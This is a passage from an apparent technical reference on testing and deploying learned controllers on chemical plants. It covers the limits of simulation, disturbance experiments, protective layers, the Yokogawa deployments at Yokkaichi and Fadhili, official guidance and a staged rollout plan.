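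MPC with a safety margin is the natural starting point for a plant with a reliable model that a solver can handle. Learned values are worth adding if a short horizon causes poor control. A safety filter makes more sense for a learned policy that already performs well but occasionally breaks a limit. If the simulator is too complex for online optimisation, constraint tightening still works, because it only needs simulated runs. On a batch plant that already follows a recipe, learning the recipe's settings is the smallest change and the easiest for operators to check.

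Some of these methods also work together. A policy trained with a back-off should need fewer corrections from a filter, and the spread measured in the simulated runs can help set the filter's own margin.

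## What a pass in simulation says about a real plant

A controller that passes 3,000 random test runs without a failure probably fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, but that bound holds only for the simulator and the conditions tested. A real plant may also have conditions nobody modelled, such as a fouled cooling jacket or a faulty sensor, and more runs in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the failures they cause. If the simulator represents 95% of the plant's runs well, but the other 5% involve such conditions and the controller fails in half of those, its overall failure rate could be about 2.6%, or 26 times the bound (calculated for this reference).

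### Where a plant departs from its model

In their survey, Bloor and colleagues distinguish models with the right equations but uncertain constants from models whose equations may be wrong. Uncertain constants are easier to test for, because a tester can draw new values for every run, as the back-off methods do. Wrong equations are harder to test for. If a simulator has no term for fouling, the jacket stays clean in every run, so the runs can't show how the controller would handle a fouled one.

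Near a limit, a small error in the model can turn a pass into a failure. In the earlier stirred-tank example, full cooling from the first step prevents a runaway from the hottest start. If the jacket transfers 10% less heat than the model assumes, the reactor runs away even with full cooling. If the jacket transfers heat as modelled but full cooling begins 12 seconds late, the reactor also runs away (both results calculated for this reference).

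Thermometers and valves can easily add delays of that size. The survey describes a polymerisation study by Ma and colleagues that dealt with delays by adding past measurements to the controller's inputs. The extra inputs should help little unless the training simulator has a similar delay.

Measurement noise, set at 0.1% in the example code, is the only source of uncertainty in PC-Gym's main benchmark. This noise roughly averages out over a few steps, but a stuck sensor gives the same wrong reading every time. Suppose the stirred tank's level sensor sticks at 0.60 m, a little below normal, and the controller cuts the outflow to 0.08 m³/min to raise the level. The real level climbs from 0.659 m and the tank overflows about 26 steps later (calculated for this reference). The recorded level stays within its range throughout, so a failure count based on sensor readings would miss the overflow.

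Real plants also change over time, as raw materials vary between batches and catalysts lose activity. Bloor and colleagues describe several ways to adapt a controller. One study trains a policy on an approximate model and then continues training it on the true process. Another uses reinforcement learning to keep updating the constants in an MPC model. Adaptation can correct errors that simulation would not expose, but each update produces a slightly different controller, so the failure rate measured for the old one no longer applies.

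### A disturbance outside the training range

PC-Gym includes a small experiment on unfamiliar disturbances. The task was to hold the reactor at 340 K while the feed temperature changed. The feed started each run at 350 K, jumped to a value between 330 and 370 K a third of the way through, and returned to 350 K for the last third. Bloor and colleagues trained one SAC controller and one DDPG controller on these runs for 50,000 steps each, with default settings, and then measured how far each fell short of PC-Gym's ideal MPC controller.

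| Feed temperature in the test | SAC's gap | DDPG's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ten draws from the training range (mean) | 76.58 | 138.97 |
| 375 K | 525.08 | 408.3 |

Within the training range, SAC's strong corrections worked better than DDPG's milder ones. At 375 K, only 5 K beyond that range, SAC overcorrected and caused a large spike in the reactor temperature, and DDPG performed better. Anyone choosing between them on the first row alone would have picked SAC, despite its worse performance at 375 K.

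Some of the increase comes from the size of the disturbance rather than from leaving the training range. A feed at 375 K is 25 K from normal, while the feeds used in training were 10 K away on average. In a simple linear plant with squared errors, that difference alone would make the gap about 4.7 times as large. SAC's gap grew by a factor of 6.9 and DDPG's by 2.9 (calculated for this reference). A test at 370 K, the edge of the training range, would have helped separate the effect of a larger disturbance from that of an unfamiliar one.

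The evidence is also thin because it comes from one trained controller per algorithm and a single disturbance outside the range. Bloor and colleagues don't report whether the spike would have broken a temperature limit. The gaps are on a different scale from PC-Gym's main results, where SAC's gap on this reactor was 0.014, so they can only be compared within the table.

The printed code draws the random feed temperature once, when it creates the list of settings. Unless the training program rebuilds the environment for every run, the controller trains on a single disturbance instead of a range. PC-Gym also adds the disturbance to the controller's observations, so both controllers had direct access to the feed temperature. On a plant that doesn't measure feed temperature, they could respond only after the change had affected the reactor.

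Training on a wider range, such as 320 to 380 K, would probably help at 375 K, but the controller could still fail outside that range. It's more informative to increase the disturbance in testing until the controller fails, then compare the failure point with the worst conditions in the plant's records.

### The layers around a controller

On a real plant, other equipment and people can stop a controller's bad action from causing an accident. The examples below are for the stirred tank and use illustrative alarm and trip settings.

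| Layer | What it does on the tank | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on each setting and its rate of change | keeps the coolant between 15 and 35 °C | actions within the caps can still cause a runaway |
| Alarm and operator | alerts the operator at 60 °C, who switches the learned controller off | the tank can overheat before anyone reacts |
| Independent shutdown system | closes the feed valve when a separate level switch trips at 0.95 m | a sensor or valve that it shares with the controller |

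Engineers call the last layer a safety instrumented system. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, grades them by how likely they are to fail when needed. To be independent, the system needs its own sensors, logic and valves. If the shutdown system relied on the stuck level sensor in the earlier example, it would miss the overflow as the controller did. Even a mathematically sound safety filter isn't independent if it runs on the same computer and uses the same readings as the learned policy.

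A failed run in simulation may correspond to a safe trip on the plant. When the level switch closes the feed, the plant loses some production but no liquid spills. For the same run, SMPL would have recorded an overflow and given the full penalty.

A runaway is harder to stop. At the worst concentration, full cooling can't stop it once the temperature reaches 69 °C, so a trip at 85 °C that only opened the coolant valve would come too late. The shutdown system would need a stronger action, such as draining the tank into a cold quench vessel or injecting a substance that stops the reaction. Before treating simulated failures as harmless trips, the designer should add the trip to the simulator and check that it works from the states the learned controller reaches.

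Frequent trips matter even if each one is safe, because the shutdown system itself sometimes fails. If it fails once in every 100 times it is needed, a controller that causes one trip a year will cause an unprotected event about once a century, and one that causes a trip every week will cause one about every two years. If the stirred tank's controller failed in 1% of ten-minute runs, and normal operation were as hard as the test, the plant would trip about 526 times a year (all calculated for this reference). Each trip also forces a restart, which takes the plant through conditions that the controller may never have trained on. Operators who see too many trips may also be tempted to bypass the shutdown system.

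### Learned controllers on working plants

The best-documented deployment is on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, announced that its reinforcement-learning algorithm, FKDPP, had run part of the column for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing, according to Yokogawa (2023). *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026), written for Yokogawa, reports that the controller had completed three years of full operation by July 2026.

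The controller sets two valves that determine how much waste heat the column uses. It has to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as little extra steam as possible. Operators had previously set both valves by hand. MPC is the usual first choice, but Chai notes that earlier attempts with it and with rule-based automation had failed.

In a more recent project, several FKDPP controllers run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases (Yokogawa, 2025).

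| | Yokkaichi column | Fadhili gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller sets | two waste-heat valves | parts of the acid gas removal unit; valves not named |
| Time in operation | 35 days in 2022, then nearly a year of testing, then full operation | announced in October 2025, with evaluation still under way |
| Stated limits | liquid level within 5% of its target | none |
| Fallback | stop the AI and return to normal control; existing interlocks | the plant's existing safety functions |
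| Reported savings | 40% of the steam used to hold the level under manual control | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power |

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated case study, describes the level limit and the fallback at Yokkaichi, based on interviews with plant staff. The staff also recall that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The operators have since become comfortable with it, and the team now wants to hold the level within about 2%.

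All of these accounts come from the company that sells the controller. They describe stable operation and good product, but they don't give the number of trips, limit violations or operator takeovers. Even if the 35-day test had none, its 840 hours would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one failure every 280 hours. Three years without a failure would lower that upper bound to about one a year (both figures calculated for this reference). The long record is therefore much stronger evidence than the 35-day test, provided the controller stayed the same.

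It's unclear whether the same control model stayed in use after the plant was modified. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says that it did, after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. The case study describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. The two accounts may refer to different changes. If the model did change, though, the 35 winter days and the following year tested two different controllers, which weakens the claim that one model coped with a modified plant.

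The column is also a relatively safe place to start. People had run those valves by hand, so the process must be slow enough for an operator to take over. The stirred tank can go from its hottest starting condition to 100 °C in about 24 seconds, so success at Yokkaichi is little evidence that a learned controller could safely run a reactor like that.

These controllers are becoming easier to buy. Yokogawa (2026) announced in a Japanese-language notice that CENTUM R7.02, the latest version of its plant control system, would go on sale on 19 November with AI functions as standard, including support for "AI control". A plant that can switch on a similar function from a menu will still need to do most of the checks done in the 2022 project, which took 18 months.

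### Official guidance and the operator as fallback

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that run physical equipment. The guidance applies to machine learning in general, including reinforcement learning. The agencies ask plant owners to understand the risks, decide whether AI suits the task, test models continuously, and build in oversight and failsafe measures.

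Several of the listed risks apply directly to learned controllers. A model can become less accurate as new data diverge from its training data or when the production process changes. False alarms can distract operators or cause unnecessary downtime. Attackers may manipulate a model or its software to bypass safety measures, which is another reason to keep the shutdown system separate.

The guidance also warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment manually. That is a problem for the fallback at Yokkaichi, which requires someone to set the two valves by hand again. Yokogawa lists the end of round-the-clock manual control as one of the benefits, so after three years some operators may have had little practice. Regular shifts with the learned controller switched off would keep the fallback usable, though the plant would use some extra steam.

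### From the simulator to supervised operation

The sequence below extends the one at Yokkaichi, where the team checked the controller against past and live data before connecting it to the plant.

| Step | What to do | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stress the simulator | Add delays, stuck sensors, fouling and disturbances beyond the training range, and find where the controller fails | Evidence from simulation: PC-Gym's reversal and the stirred-tank calculations |
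| 2. Replay past operation | Give the controller old plant data, including past incidents, and examine the actions it proposes | Engineering practice, used at Yokkaichi |
| 3. Test the protections | Trip the shutdown system on purpose, and practise switching the controller off | Engineering practice |
| 4. Run on live data, disconnected | Record the proposed actions and ask experienced operators to judge them | Engineering practice, used at Yokkaichi |
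| 5. Let operators enter the actions | Have them type in each proposed setting, or refuse it and record why | Engineering practice, used at Yokkaichi |
| 6. Connect a few valves | Start with small permitted moves, a slow part of the plant and an operator on watch | Engineering practice; two valves at Yokkaichi, three phases at Fadhili |
| 7. Extend gradually | Set the number of clean hours required in advance, and count trips, alarms and takeovers | Statistics for the number of hours; practice for the rest |

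The Yokkaichi project followed steps 2, 4, 5 and 6 and succeeded, but one success can't show which of those steps were necessary. Finding out would require comparing it with projects that skipped a step or failed, and companies rarely publish those.

Replaying old data can reveal a strange proposal from the new controller but not how the plant would have responded to it, because the record contains only the plant's response to the old controller's action. The simulator can fill that gap only where it is accurate, so it helps to check it against the same records first, especially if it was built from them. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), a trade publication, describes a version of Yokogawa's method that builds the simulator from two years of process history. If nothing went badly wrong in those two years, the simulator was built without data on how the plant behaves when something does.

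In step 5, the plant responds to the learned controller's choices for the first time, and a person can stop each one. This step suits processes that need a new setting every few minutes. The stirred tank needs a decision every six seconds, which is too fast for an operator to review each action, so the designer would have to replace this step with very tight caps on the controller's moves or leave that loop to a conventional controller.

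The count of clean hours in step 7 should restart from zero whenever the model, the plant or the range of permitted actions changes. Few plants will wait for three clean years before extending the controller's use, so for most of that time they must rely on the independent shutdown system for assurance that the operating record can't yet provide.
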